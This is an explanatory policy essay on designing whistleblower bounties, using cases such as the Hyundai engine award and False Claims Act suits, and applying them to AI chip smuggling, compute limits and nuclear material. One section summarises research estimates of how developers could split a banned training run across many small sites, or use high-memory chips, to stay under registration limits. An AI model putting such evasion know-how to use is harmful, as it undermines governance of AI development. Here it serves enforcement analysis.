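# Bounties for reporting violations of technology restrictions: how to design them, and what past schemes show

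## How enforcement bounties work

An enforcement bounty is a payment to a private person whose information or lawsuit leads to a penalty against someone who broke a rule. An informant is anyone who reports a violation hoping for a bounty, and an insider is an informant who learned of the violation by working for or with the violator. The largest schemes today are American and cover fraud against the government, securities violations and tax evasion. Smaller ones cover vehicle defects and wildlife trafficking, and recent proposals would extend bounties to advanced AI.

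*Whither Whistleblowing* (Engstrom 2014) defines a bounty as a payout separate from compensation for any harm the informant has suffered. For example, if a faulty machine injures a worker, she can sue for damages to cover her medical bills. If a colleague reports the forged inspection record behind the accident and receives a share of the fine, that share is a bounty. Agencies tend to call bounties "awards" or "rewards" instead.

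### Why governments pay

Outsiders can see when a factory dumps dye into a river, but they wouldn't notice an altered test record, and no agency can afford to put an inspector beside everyone who keeps records. Medieval English kings had a similar shortage of officers. Lockhart (2024), in *The Inside Track*, a study of reward schemes for economic crime, traces enforcement bounties to statutes such as one of 1318, which let private people keep part of the proceeds from suing merchants who broke the price rules for wine.

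People who see a hidden violation usually work for the violator and have little to gain by reporting it. The public benefits from the report, but the informant risks a job, a career and sometimes a lawsuit. Legislators have more often responded with laws against retaliation than with payments. Nyreröd argues in *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes* that such laws seldom bring employees forward, because reporting mostly harms the person who does it. The early record of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that protects employees of listed companies, supports this argument. Hickey (2015), in *Incentivizing Whistleblowing in the United States*, cites a study by the legal scholar Richard Moberly in which employees won 3.6% of their retaliation claims at the first stage and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. Even a protection law that worked perfectly would only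 leave informants as well off as if they had stayed silent.

Many governments have heard this reasoning and still declined to pay. Britain's two main financial regulators opposed rewards in 2014, and the European Commission left rewards out of its 2018 whistleblower package. Critics say that money taints a civic duty and that paid informing recalls the Nazi and Soviet states. Nyreröd replies that those states also had police and tax collectors, and that a democracy can use the same tool to enforce laws its voters support, with fair trials and proportionate penalties. This answers the historical objection fairly well, but it does less to address the worry that paid witnesses are unreliable. How serious that problem is depends on how a scheme tests its evidence.

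### One bounty from start to finish

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, made its first whistleblower award in November 2021. NHTSA's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award* redacts the informant's name, but Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) identifies him as Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. His case went through six steps, and a bounty can fail at any of them.

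The case began with an alleged violation in how Hyundai and its sister company Kia handled an engine defect. Parts inside Hyundai's Theta II engine could break, which stalled the car and in the worst cases punctured the engine block, leaked oil and started a fire. NHTSA concluded that the companies had recalled cars late and filed inaccurate reports, and it put the number of vehicles in the late recalls at more than 1.6 million. A bounty can only work if someone witnesses the violation and can tell that it is one. Kim was able to do this because he worked on Hyundai's quality strategy team.

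Kim first raised the matter inside the company, but others there rebuffed him, and in August 2016 he reported it to the agency. According to the Taipei Times (2017), he gave it 250 pages of internal documents on the engine and nine other faults. Hyundai fired him that November, alleging he had leaked trade secrets, and took him back only after a South Korean government body ruled in his favour. In the meantime, police searched his house, and he supported his family on savings and loans, as he told Reuters' *Blowing the whistle in South Korea* (2017).

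This step usually fails because people who know about a violation don't report it. Kim told Yang (2021), a Reuters reporter, that the compensation he expected from the United States outweighed what he had to sacrifice at home. This is good evidence that the money mattered to him, though he said it just after winning the award, and in 2017 he had given another reason, that the problems would stay buried without him. He was also relying on an untried scheme. Congress had created it only in 2015, and the agency did not finish writing its rules until December 2024, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) notes.

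The agency then had to check the evidence. It opened two investigations on 18 May 2017, nine months after Kim's first visit. Over several years, he gave repeated interviews and explained how decisions moved through the Korean parent company. At this stage, a good report can get lost among bad ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, runs a much busier scheme. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips in one year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people.

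The ruling consisted of two settlements that the companies signed on 23 November 2020, which set penalties of $210 million. An agency can also drop a case, lose it, or win a penalty too small for a bounty, since both the car-safety scheme and the SEC's pay only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

The government can collect much less than the stated penalty. Hyundai and Kia faced $210 million in penalties but paid $81 million in January 2021, $54 million from Hyundai and $27 million from Kia. They could spend another $56 million on their own safety work, and would owe the last $73 million only if they committed further violations. In some other car-safety settlements, the government has collected 30% or less of the stated penalty. In 2025, the SEC approved an award to an informant but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money from the violator.

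The final step is payment. The agency gave Kim $24.3 million, which was 30% of the $81 million and the most the law allowed. He had asked for $41.1 million, arguing that the $56 million of safety spending should count too. The agency refused because the statute ties awards to money "collected", but it promised him the same share of any of the $56 million it might later receive. His award came to about 12% of the headline penalty and arrived more than five years after his report.

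Informants can also receive nothing at this last step. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded over $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275. Common grounds for denial are that the claimant's information was not original or that investigators never used it, so not all of the 275 deserved an award.

Lockhart adds publicity as a final phase, because payments can attract new informants and worry potential violators only if people hear about them. The British tax authority pays informants but leaves the sums out of its annual accounts. Outsiders learned that it paid £509,000 in 2022–23 mainly through freedom-of-information requests.

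### Three forms, and two relatives

In a qui tam suit, a private person called the relator sues on the government's behalf in return for a share of the money recovered. The name comes from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. Under the US False Claims Act, for instance, a clerk who discovers that their hospital has sent false invoices to a public health programme can sue the hospital.

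Under an agency award, an informant supplies a tip, and the agency investigates, decides whether to act and pays the informant if it succeeds. Kim's $24.3 million is an example. Lockhart finds that countries that pay informants have overwhelmingly chosen this form. South Korea's anti-corruption commission can also pay up to about $391,000 for information that saved the government money but did not lead to a successful prosecution. Officials in North American schemes told Lockhart that they would like a similar power, because some valuable tips don't lead to any recovery.

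The third form is a fixed sum for a conviction. Eighteenth-century English law, for example, promised such a reward to those who brought a highway robber to justice. The sum does not depend on the offender's wealth, so the state can offer it even where it cannot collect a fine. The state must then find the money elsewhere, and the informant is paid only if the offender is convicted.

Leniency often appears beside these instruments but differs from them. It reduces or waives punishment for offenders who report an offence in which they took part. The government gives up a fine it might have collected, and a bystander who did no wrong gains nothing, whereas a bounty can go to either an offender or a bystander. An offender can also receive a bounty and still be punished. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who exposed tax evasion through the Swiss bank UBS, served two and a half years in prison for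 his own part, and the US government paid him $104 million for his information.

A bug bounty is very different from an enforcement bounty. In a bug bounty, a software company pays outsiders who find flaws in its product so that it can repair them. The company invites the search and pays from its own budget, and the flaws need not break any rule. An enforcement bounty rewards reports of violations, which the violator has not invited anyone to look for. The difference matters for dangerous technology because a developer could run a generous bug bounty on its product while hiding a breach of the law from its regulator.

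### When a bounty deters

Paying informants makes sense as deterrence only if it changes what a potential violator expects to lose. The standard measure is the expected penalty:

expected penalty = p × F

Here F is the fine and p is the probability that the government catches the violator and makes it pay. A firm that cares only about money will break the rule whenever its gain is larger than p × F.

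Suppose a firm gains $40 million by breaking a rule and the fine is $120 million. If p, the probability of being fined, is 0.2, the expected penalty is $24 million. The firm comes out $16 million ahead on average, so the fine does not deter it, even though the fine is three times the gain. If p is 0.5, the expected penalty is $60 million and the violation is no longer profitable. The fine deters the firm only when p is higher than the gain divided by the fine, which here is 40/120, or one third.

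A p of one third is hard to reach because a case like Kim's can fail at several steps. Suppose that informants report 70% of violations, that 80% of those reports pass the check, that 80% of the remaining cases end in a ruling, and that the government collects the full fine in 75% of those. These figures are invented, and they ignore violations that inspectors find unaided. Multiplying them gives a p of 0.336 and an expected penalty of $40.3 million, slightly more than the gain. If the share of violations reported falls from 70% to 65%, the expected penalty drops to $37.4 million and breaking the rule is profitable again.

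A bounty mainly affects the first of those numbers, but it can also reduce the second. Engstrom argues that an agency with a fixed budget that receives more tips must either ignore some of them or spend less time on each. Its screening becomes less accurate, so a given violator may be less likely to be punished, and more reporting can reduce deterrence. He concedes that this holds only past the point where lost accuracy outweighs the extra reports, and he calls the assumption plausible rather than certain.

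Fining innocent firms is unjust, and it also weakens deterrence. Engstrom draws on the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who showed that punishing the innocent and failing to punish the guilty both have this effect. In the example above, suppose p is 0.5, but firms that obey the rule also face a 0.2 chance of a wrongful $120 million fine. A firm then expects to pay $24 million in fines if it obeys and $60 million if it breaks the rule. Breaking the rule adds only $36 million in expected fines, less than the $40 million the firm gains.

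The formula leaves out prison, lost licences and lost customers, all of which deter violations too. It also assumes that firms know p, but most are probably guessing.

### Four kinds of bad report

A scheme that pays for reports will attract four kinds of unwanted reports. A remedy for one kind can do nothing about another or make it worse.

A fabricated claim is an accusation that the accuser knows to be false, or one about an offence that the accuser staged or provoked. The remedy is to punish lying severely enough to offset the incentive to lie for the reward. FREE Policy Briefs' *Rewarding Whistleblowers to Fight Corruption* (2017) reports very few known cases of fabrication in the United States, but also describes a formal model in which penalties offset that incentive only where courts are accurate. Courts that cannot distinguish true accusations from false ones cannot reliably identify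 which accusers to punish.

A trivial claim truthfully reports a technical breach that does little or no harm, so penalties for lying do not deter it. To discourage such claims, the designer has to narrow what earns a reward. The $1 million floor in American schemes does this in part, and the car-safety law goes further by limiting rewards to information about problems likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. Neither limit would stop a fabricator, who can invent a large and dangerous offence.

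Honest mistakes should be treated more gently than lies. An engineer who sees only part of a test programme may infer a cover-up that never happened. If the law punishes her as a liar, colleagues who are right but unsure will keep quiet. It is better to check reports carefully and confidentially before charging anyone. Lawyers can also help catch mistakes earlier, since Lockhart observes that those paid only when the informant wins have a reason to verify and organise the evidence before submitting it.

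Finally, a report can be true and serious but come too late to prevent the harm. It still supports deterrence because the violator pays a fine, but the fine does not undo an engine fire or recover a pathogen that has left the laboratory. Where the reward is a share of the fine, an informant may gain by waiting while the offence grows. Agencies can counter this by reducing rewards for unjustified delay, as the SEC did with eight awards in fiscal 2025. Such cuts encourage informants to report sooner but do not address delays within agencies. In Kim's case, the agency took nine months to open an investigation.

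## Deciding which technology restrictions a bounty can enforce

Kim Gwang-ho's award in the Hyundai case depended on four conditions, which a designer can turn into tests for any other restriction:

1. Witness: someone who is not loyal to the violator sees the violation and can recognise it.
2. Definition: the rule says what counts as a breach.
3. Proof: an agency or court can check the evidence.
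4. Reach: the government can find the violator and make it pay.

The chances of passing each test multiply, like those for the steps of a single case. With a 0.9 chance on each of three tests and a 0.05 chance on the last, the violator pays less than 4% of the time. A restriction that fails a test may still be a good law, since enforcing some rules depends more on inspectors, licences and intelligence work than on informants.

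### Who notices a hidden violation

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from securities lawsuits, leaving out suits that looked frivolous. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, and journalists and industry regulators about 13% each. Auditors and the SEC, which have a formal duty to watch company accounts, exposed about 10% and 7%, together roughly as many as employees.

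The study also suggests that bounties bring witnesses forward. Health-care fraud often involves overcharging the government, so employees in that industry can seek bounties through qui tam suits. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care cases, compared with 14% of cases in other industries. But there were few health-care cases, and health care differs from other industries in more than its access to bounties. The sample also excludes undetected frauds.

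For a technology restriction, the designer should ask who would come across evidence of a violation during ordinary work. A large workforce helps only if some workers understand what they are looking at and have no share in the profits.

### Smuggled AI chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces these controls. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) describes three cases from 2024 in which smugglers moved nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $230 million, to China.

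Many people can witness a shipment like this. Grunewald lists employees of exporters, server makers and distributors, as well as resellers and data-centre operators in the countries that the chips pass through. Some will talk even without a reward. In early 2025, Singaporean authorities arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports chip bounties and employs Grunewald, so these two sources are not independent.)

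Outsiders can also spot violations, but they tend to spot them late. TechInsights, a research firm, examined a Huawei AI chip and found that it appeared to come from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. By then, Huawei had used front companies to obtain millions of chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits. An employee who suspected those front companies could have reported them much earlier.

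Chip smuggling is less clearly defined. The controls are fairly clear about which chips need a licence, but an exporter's liability often depends on what it knew. Grunewald notes that criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, and that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of "knowledge". Export law does treat wilful avoidance as knowledge, as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out. The article also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. He maintained that the company never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

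Confirming that chips had reached China would add little to such a case. An informant could help much more by describing how a sales team ignored warnings about a customer, which insiders can witness but satellite images and customs records don't show.

Investigators can check much of the evidence. The 2024 cases relied on procurement records, warehouse visits and interviews with smugglers, all of which an agency could follow up with subpoenas or help from foreign police.

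A more serious problem is that the United States may be unable to collect fines from foreign smugglers. Small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia seem to handle much of the smuggling, and many have no US presence. Suppose one of them ships $100 million of servers to China. BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, so the fine could be $200 million, and a 30% bounty would be $60 million. If the United States can seize only $2 million of the reseller's assets, the bounty falls to $600,000, and the informant gets nothing if there are no assets to seize.

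Grunewald replies that many of the companies involved are large and have a US presence, and that foreign firms such as TSMC often depend on American customers or banks. A bounty would therefore put the most pressure on the big companies that make and distribute servers, and would affect small resellers mainly by making those companies more careful about whom they supply.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

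The US Congress has been considering a bounty for these violations. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as Representative Thomas Kean introduced it in the House in late 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fine that BIS collects if it imposes a fine above $1 million. The bill mostly copies the SEC's programme. Foreign citizens could claim the bounty, which matters because most export violations happen abroad.

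Under the bill, informants could report anonymously, directly or through a lawyer, but the Commerce secretary could require a name before paying. An employer who retaliated would owe the informant reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs, though anyone who knowingly made a false report would not be protected. Compliance staff, auditors and senior staff who handle internal reports of violations usually could not claim a bounty for what they learned in those jobs. There are exceptions, for example when 120 days have passed since they warned the company.

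The money would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. At the end of each year, the fund would keep $100 million, or enough to cover pending awards if that is more, and send the rest to the Treasury.

Supporters argue that BIS is short of information and that the scheme would pay for itself. According to IAPS, the penalty in just one of the smuggling cases worth over $100 million could have exceeded the agency's 2025 budget of $191 million. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, which could have meant a $300 million award for whoever exposed the violation. A Treasury scheme already pays for some reports about sanctions and money laundering, but not when BIS alone imposes a civil penalty.

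The fund might not have enough money at first to pay informants. Grunewald and IAPS both answer that BIS already collects substantial penalties, which IAPS puts at a median of $29 million a year since 2011. But the text Kean introduced would put a fine into the fund only if an informant's information had started the case or decided its outcome. The fines BIS collects now would therefore not help, and the first informants might wait years for their cases to bring in money. A legislature could fix this by lending the fund money or paying all export fines into it from the start.

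People might also stage violations to claim the reward. Grunewald points out that conspirators who staged their own violation would lose money, since they would pay the whole fine and get back at most 30% of it. He concedes that an employee could still profit by tricking an employer into breaking the rules, though he knows of no such case in other successful programmes. IAPS warns that BIS might pursue unjust penalties if it could spend the proceeds on enforcement in general, so it recommends limiting the fund to awards and the costs of running the scheme.

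The doubt about whether BIS could process the tips is harder to answer. The bill gives the agency 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. If BIS received a tenth of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC counted in fiscal 2025, it would have to judge about 52 a week. When Grunewald wrote in June 2025, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

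IAPS responds that informants would bring better leads as well as more of them, and that BIS is getting more money. Lokmat Times' *US House of Representatives backs sweeping security curbs on China* (2026) reports that the funding bill the House passed in January 2026 gave BIS another $44 million, for a total of $235 million. That should help, but complex cases will probably stay slow. Since 2024, the government has been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips, and the inquiry was still open in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Megaspeed says it follows the law. The bounty bill's 60-day limit covers only the first review, after which BIS would have to finish within "a reasonable amount of time".

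The Senate unanimously passed its own version, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), on 20 May 2026. It keeps the 10% to 30% range but entitles informants to an update every 30 days, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mike Rounds). The text Kean introduced allowed up to 180 days between updates.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved an amended version of Kean's bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate's bill moved to the House in May, and its last recorded action was on 21 May (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). As of early December, there was no sign that the full House had voted on either version.

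Congressional leaders have focused on other chip bills. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in December that they had cleared three for the annual defence package, covering export approvals, chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. The whistleblower bill was not among them. A new Congress takes office on 3 January (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). If the whistleblower bill has not become law by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

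### A limit on training compute

Some laws and proposals regulate AI by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency duties on developers of models above 10²⁶. Both laws allow training above their thresholds. A treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s.

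A numerical limit does well on definition. The standard estimate of training compute is:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, just over the proposed treaty limit. An engineer who knew those two figures could recognise the breach, and an agency could check them against training logs, chip purchases and electricity bills.

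A developer might try to hide a large training run by splitting it among many small sites. Rahman (2026) modelled this approach in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging compressed updates with the others, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough. Rahman estimates that a developer could keep every site below the treaty's registration limit and still exceed 10²⁴ operations with two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with 34 sites and $31 million, and 10²⁶ with 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The larger estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate from much smaller experiments.

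Rahman rates whistleblower programmes "High" against private evaders because splitting up a training run takes more people. Someone has to buy, install and maintain the equipment at each site, and everyone who does so could report it. The effect can be large. If n people each have an independent chance q of reporting, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each member of a team independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a team of 10 has about a 10% chance of exposure and a team of 100 has about a 63% chance. Real teams face a lower risk because evaders can choose people they trust, and because the same fears keep many members quiet at once.

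This argument is weakest for a run split across two sites, which is also the cheapest way to evade the restriction. Two sites might need only a handful of people, all of whom the developer could pick for their loyalty. Larger networks need more workers, but many would see very little of the project. A technician who installs 16 chips in a rented room may not know they are for a banned training run, and so wouldn't think to report it. Rahman's "High" rating therefore fits a run across hundreds of sites, provided that the developer cannot keep each worker ignorant of the whole, but it fits a two-site run much less well. The ratings are also his own judgement, since nobody has tested a bounty against illegal training.

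The rule's wording can increase the number of witnesses. The proposed treaty limits clusters only by processing power, so a developer could stay under the limit by using older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's A100 chips fall just under the limit but hold more than three times the memory of 16 H100s, which lets each site train a bigger model. Rahman recommends a separate limit on memory. He estimates that evaders would then need about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality, which would raise their costs and involve more people who might talk.

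Rahman rates whistleblower programmes "Low" against states. An American scheme cannot easily reach people working on another government's secret project, and it has no practical way to fine that government or protect the informant from it. He rates chip registries, short-notice inspections and limits on memory as medium against states, and would combine them with intelligence work.

Even against private developers, a bounty could fail because the penalty is too small. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the chip bill pays awards only for fines above $1 million. If California copied that minimum, reporting a single violation of SB 53 could never earn an award.

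### Secret nuclear material

Congress passed the Atomic Weapons Rewards Act in 1955, when US officials worried that Soviet agents might smuggle a bomb into the country. The law offers up to $500,000 for original information that leads the government to an atomic weapon or special nuclear material that someone has illegally brought into the United States, or made or acquired there. Special nuclear material means plutonium and certain kinds of enriched uranium. The law also covers information about attempts and plots. The 1955 maximum would be worth roughly $6 million today, but Congress has not raised it.

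Restrictions on nuclear material are well defined, and violations are relatively easy to prove, because the law specifies the materials and a laboratory can identify any that investigators find. Getting witnesses is harder, because a small amount of plutonium needs little space and a plot may involve only a few people.

Two features of the law help when violators are out of reach. The government pays the reward from public money, so an informant can be paid even if a foreign agent or state never pays a fine. The law also lets officials admit a foreign informant and their family as permanent residents, which gives insiders in a hostile state somewhere safe to go.

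No payment under the law is well known. This could mean that there were few plots to report, that the reward did not persuade anyone, or that intelligence agencies kept a payment secret. The law shows that a legislature can design a bounty for people it could never fine, but gives little evidence that such a bounty works.

The same design could help with smuggled chips. When a reseller has no money, the chips may be the most valuable thing the government can seize. Kean's bill lists forfeited property among the outcomes its scheme should reward, but its award formula counts only fines. A legislature could instead pay informants a share of the chips' value, or a fixed sum for leading investigators to them. Using public money would make the reward more reliable, but it wouldn't give a penniless smuggler any more to lose.

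### Why a ban on "pushing AI forward" is too vague

Suppose a legislature offered a bounty for reporting anyone who pushes AI forward. That phrase would cover a company training a larger model than any before it. It might also cover a student who publishes a more efficient training method, a hospital that improves its software for reading scans, or a safety researcher whose tool for finding flaws in models also helps to improve them. Even if their colleagues could see and document everything they did, and all of them were easy to fine, the colleagues wouldn't know whether they had seen a violation.

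Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes fine-insured bounties as a way to stop dangerous research, deliberately accepts some of this uncertainty. It treats existing AI models and products built on them as generally acceptable, and training a more powerful base model as probably punishable. It says the exact details "can, and probably should, be left a little fuzzy".

The site does little to defend that choice, but there is a reasonable case for it. A precise line lets developers know exactly how far they can go, and Rahman's fifty A100s are an example of how someone might exploit that. AI also changes quickly, so a limit that seems strict today could miss a dangerous method next year. Developers who are unsure where the line is will probably stay further away from it. Some useful research might be lost as a result, but that might be justified if crossing the line could cause human extinction.

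Larger fines deter more lawful research. Suppose a lab expects to gain $3 million from a project it believes is lawful. With a fine of $100 million, a lab that cares only about money will drop the project if it sees more than a 3% chance that a court would disagree. With a fine of $1 billion, a 0.3% chance is enough. Extinction Bounties proposes fines that match the harm of a possible catastrophe, and suggests that even all the money in the world might be lenient. At that scale, almost any doubt about the rule would stop lawful work, including work that makes AI safer.

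A vague rule may also stop the wrong people. A cautious university group would probably give up early, while a company that is confident in its lawyers might continue. If courts then fined some lawful projects by mistake, Engstrom's point about wrongful penalties would apply, and deterrence would weaken too. Vagueness also makes insurance harder to price. The site expects insurers to audit AI labs and charge more for risky behaviour, but to do that sensibly they need to know which behaviour would lead to a fine.

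A law this vague might not survive in court either. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished state contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The justices thought employers could only guess what those words required. Whether someone is "pushing AI forward" is even harder to determine than a local wage rate.

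Clear rules can still change. A legislature could set a compute limit and let a regulator revise it each year, with new limits applying only to work that begins after they are published. The regulator could also rule on projects in advance, so that a lab with an unusual plan could find out whether it was legal without risking a ruinous fine.

A legislature can also attach bounties to duties that are easier to define than danger, such as registering a computing cluster, reporting a large training run or telling the truth to a regulator. An employee may not know whether a model is dangerous but can often tell that the company has lied about the model's size. If the legislature also wants a general clause against dangers that nobody foresaw, it can have an agency enforce that clause without a bounty.

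## Choosing between private lawsuits and rewards paid by an agency

Even when a rule passes all four tests, someone has to bring the case, either a relator (the private whistleblower) in a qui tam suit or the government in a scheme where an agency pays awards. The United States runs a large scheme of each kind, with qui tam suits under the False Claims Act and agency awards at the SEC.

### A False Claims Act suit, step by step

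Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. Today, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or knowingly withholds money owed to the government, must pay three times the government's loss (treble damages) plus a penalty for each false claim. Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial went through nearly every stage the Act allows. Willett (2026) recounts its history in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, an opinion for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

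Jackson joined Ventavia, a company that ran three of the trial's sites, in September 2020. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's protocol, and she recommended pausing enrolment. After about two weeks in the job, she also reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, and Ventavia fired her the same day.

She filed her complaint under seal in January 2021, so only the court and the government could read it. The seal lasts 60 days, and judges can extend it for good cause. During that time the Justice Department can investigate without alerting the defendant, and must decide whether to join the suit.

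If the department joins, it takes primary responsibility for the case, and the relator receives 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. If it declines, the relator can carry on alone for 25% to 30%. The larger share makes up for the extra work and the higher risk of losing. If a hospital overcharged a public health programme by $10 million, for example, treble damages would be $30 million. A successful relator would then receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the department joined and $7.5 million to $9 million if it declined, before counting any penalties.

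The government declined to join Jackson's case. The court unsealed her complaint, and she continued alone against Pfizer, Ventavia and a third company. A judge dismissed one version of her fraud claims but let her amend it, and she then alleged that Pfizer had submitted fabricated or manipulated data to the FDA. The government then joined the case to end it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for evidence. The judge agreed, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026. Jackson cannot bring the fraud claims again, though the government still could.

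Relators have little defence against the government's power to have their suits dismissed. The Act entitles them to notice and the chance of a hearing, but in *Polansky* (2023) the Supreme Court confirmed that the government can seek dismissal even after declining a case. Arnold & Porter's *The Dust Settles* (2025) describes another suit, in which the Fifth Circuit upheld a dismissal even though the trial judge had refused the relator an evidentiary hearing.

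Jackson also sued Ventavia for retaliation and lost. Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026) explains that she had complained about breaches of protocol and regulations without linking them to fraud against the government, which the False Claims Act requires for protection. The need to show such fraud would also limit the Act's use for most technology restrictions. A developer that secretly trained a model above a legal compute limit would owe nothing under the Act unless it had also lied to obtain or keep federal money.

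Some technology rules can be enforced through the False Claims Act. Government contractors often have to certify that they meet cybersecurity standards, and a false certification can become a false claim. National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026) counts nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025, totaling $52 million. But this works only against companies that take public money. The only other federal statutes that still allow qui tam suits are ones that protect Native Americans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013). A legislature that wants relators to enforce a general limit on AI or biotechnology would have to give them a new right to sue.

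### Keeping out copycats

Any law that pays people to sue must also say what a relator has to contribute. The original False Claims Act did not, and it gave relators half the proceeds. In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), electrical contractors around Pittsburgh had rigged bids on public works. The government prosecuted them, and they paid $54,000 in fines. Morris Marcus then filed a qui tam suit over the same scheme, and the government complained that he had copied its indictment. The Supreme Court ruled that the Act allowed such a suit and upheld a judgment of about $315,000.

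Other relators were filing similar suits, and Attorney General Francis Biddle asked Congress to abolish qui tam. Congress instead barred any suit that relied on information the government already had, and cut the relator's share to at most 10% in cases the government joined and 25% in cases it declined to join.

The new rule stopped useful informants as well as copycats. In 1984, Wisconsin tried to sue as a relator over a fraud on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The state had uncovered the fraud itself and reported it to federal officials, as the law required. An appeals court threw out the suit because that report meant the federal government already knew about the fraud.

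Congress reopened the Act in 1986. It raised damages from double to triple, set the present shares, protected relators against retaliation and replaced the bar on information the government already had. Two rules now do most of the work of excluding copycats:

- Under the first-to-file rule, once someone has filed a qui tam suit, nobody except the government can bring a related suit on the same facts while it is pending.
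- Under the public-disclosure rule, a court must normally dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, a federal report or a federal hearing. An "original source" can still sue. This usually means someone whose independent knowledge adds materially to the published facts and who gave it to the government before suing.

The 1943 rule depended on what was in government files, which an informant could not check. The present public-disclosure rule depends mostly on what the public can read, so an employee and her lawyer can estimate their chances before she risks her job. If a newspaper published satellite photographs of a secret data centre, for example, dozens of strangers could copy the article into complaints. The present rule would bar those complaints but still allow one from an engineer who could show what the chips inside were doing.

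The first-to-file rule encourages people to report quickly, but a relator who files in a hurry with thin evidence can block a colleague who has better documents. A designer could reduce this problem by letting the agency split one reward among several informants, as the SEC does.

### The 2025 totals

Private parties filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The previous record, set in 2024, was 980. The government opened 401 investigations of its own. Settlements and judgments came to more than $6.8 billion, also a record, and over $5.7 billion of that concerned health care. Settlements and judgments since 1986 total more than $85 billion.

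About $5.3 billion of the 2025 total came from qui tam suits. National Law Review divides that into $3.0 billion from cases the government joined and $2.3 billion from cases it declined to join. The remaining $1.5 billion of the total came from cases without a relator.

These figures include judgments that defendants are still appealing. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the government has not yet received any money from a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. The coalition supports relators, so it has no obvious motive to understate the total. Two relators won the Janssen verdict after the government had declined their case. Without that verdict, the total for declined cases would be only about $0.7 billion.

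### How well the government picks its cases

Suits that the government declines to join usually fail, and people disagree about why. Critics of qui tam say that the government joins the strong cases and leaves weak ones that waste everyone's time. Supporters answer that the cases it joins succeed because defendants fear the government, which can threaten to bar them from future public contracts. Some contractors would not survive such a ban.

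Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, tested these claims on some 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. He mostly rejects the charges that the Justice Department's decisions about which suits to join are partisan or unrelated to merit, but he found that they are strategic. They reflected how stretched the department's resources were, whether courts had weakened its power to police collusive settlements, and who the defendant was. According to Stanford Law School's account of his work, the department was less likely to join cases against the hundred largest US companies or leading defence contractors. Engstrom therefore questions judges who treat a refusal to join as a sign that the case is weak.

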